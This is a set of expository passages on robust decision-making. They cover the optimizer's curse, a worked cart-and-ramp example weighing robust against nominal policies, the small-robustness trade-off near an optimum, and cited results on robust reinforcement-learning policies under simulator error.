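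The losses in the knapsack problem come from comparing plans under the estimated weights, which is the right comparison only if the estimates are correct. An optimiser tends to select options whose estimates happen to be too good, an effect Smith and Winkler called the optimizer's curse in 2006. When much of the nominal optimum's apparent advantage comes from such errors, a robust decision can do better in practice.

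The cart did not tip over in any of the 20 fast runs in its log, so the predicted return for driving fast is 30. The robust policy drives slowly and earns 20, a third less than that prediction. But if the true tipping rate is 10%, driving fast earns only 15.8, and the robust policy earns 27% more.

Robustness may still not raise the average return. Suppose every ramp has a tipping rate of either 0% or 10%. Going slowly whenever the log is clean raises the average return only if more than 70% of the ramps with clean logs are dangerous. Because a dangerous ramp produces a clean log 12% of the time, more than 95% of all ramps would have to be dangerous. Otherwise, the guarantee protects the owners of dangerous ramps, but the owners of safe ramps lose more return in total than those owners gain.

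The trade-off is often better when the decision is an adjustable number, such as a controller gain, and only a little robustness is added. A smooth cost curve is almost flat near its minimum, so moving a small distance t from the nominal optimum raises the nominal cost only in proportion to t², while the sensitivity to model errors can fall in proportion to t. This is why Doyle's suggestion to design the filter for fictitious noise can be worthwhile.

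In Zhou and Zhu's experiments on the newsvendor and portfolio problems, for example, some set sizes were worse than others on both miss rate and regret, so enlarging the set could lower the miss rate without raising the regret.

The potential gain from a robust policy is largest when the simulator is wrong. Panaganti and Kalathil proved that the best policy for a simulator can do as badly as a random policy under the worst model in the uncertainty set, while a robust policy does much better. Their result compares worst cases, so it shows how much a robust policy can help but not how often it will.
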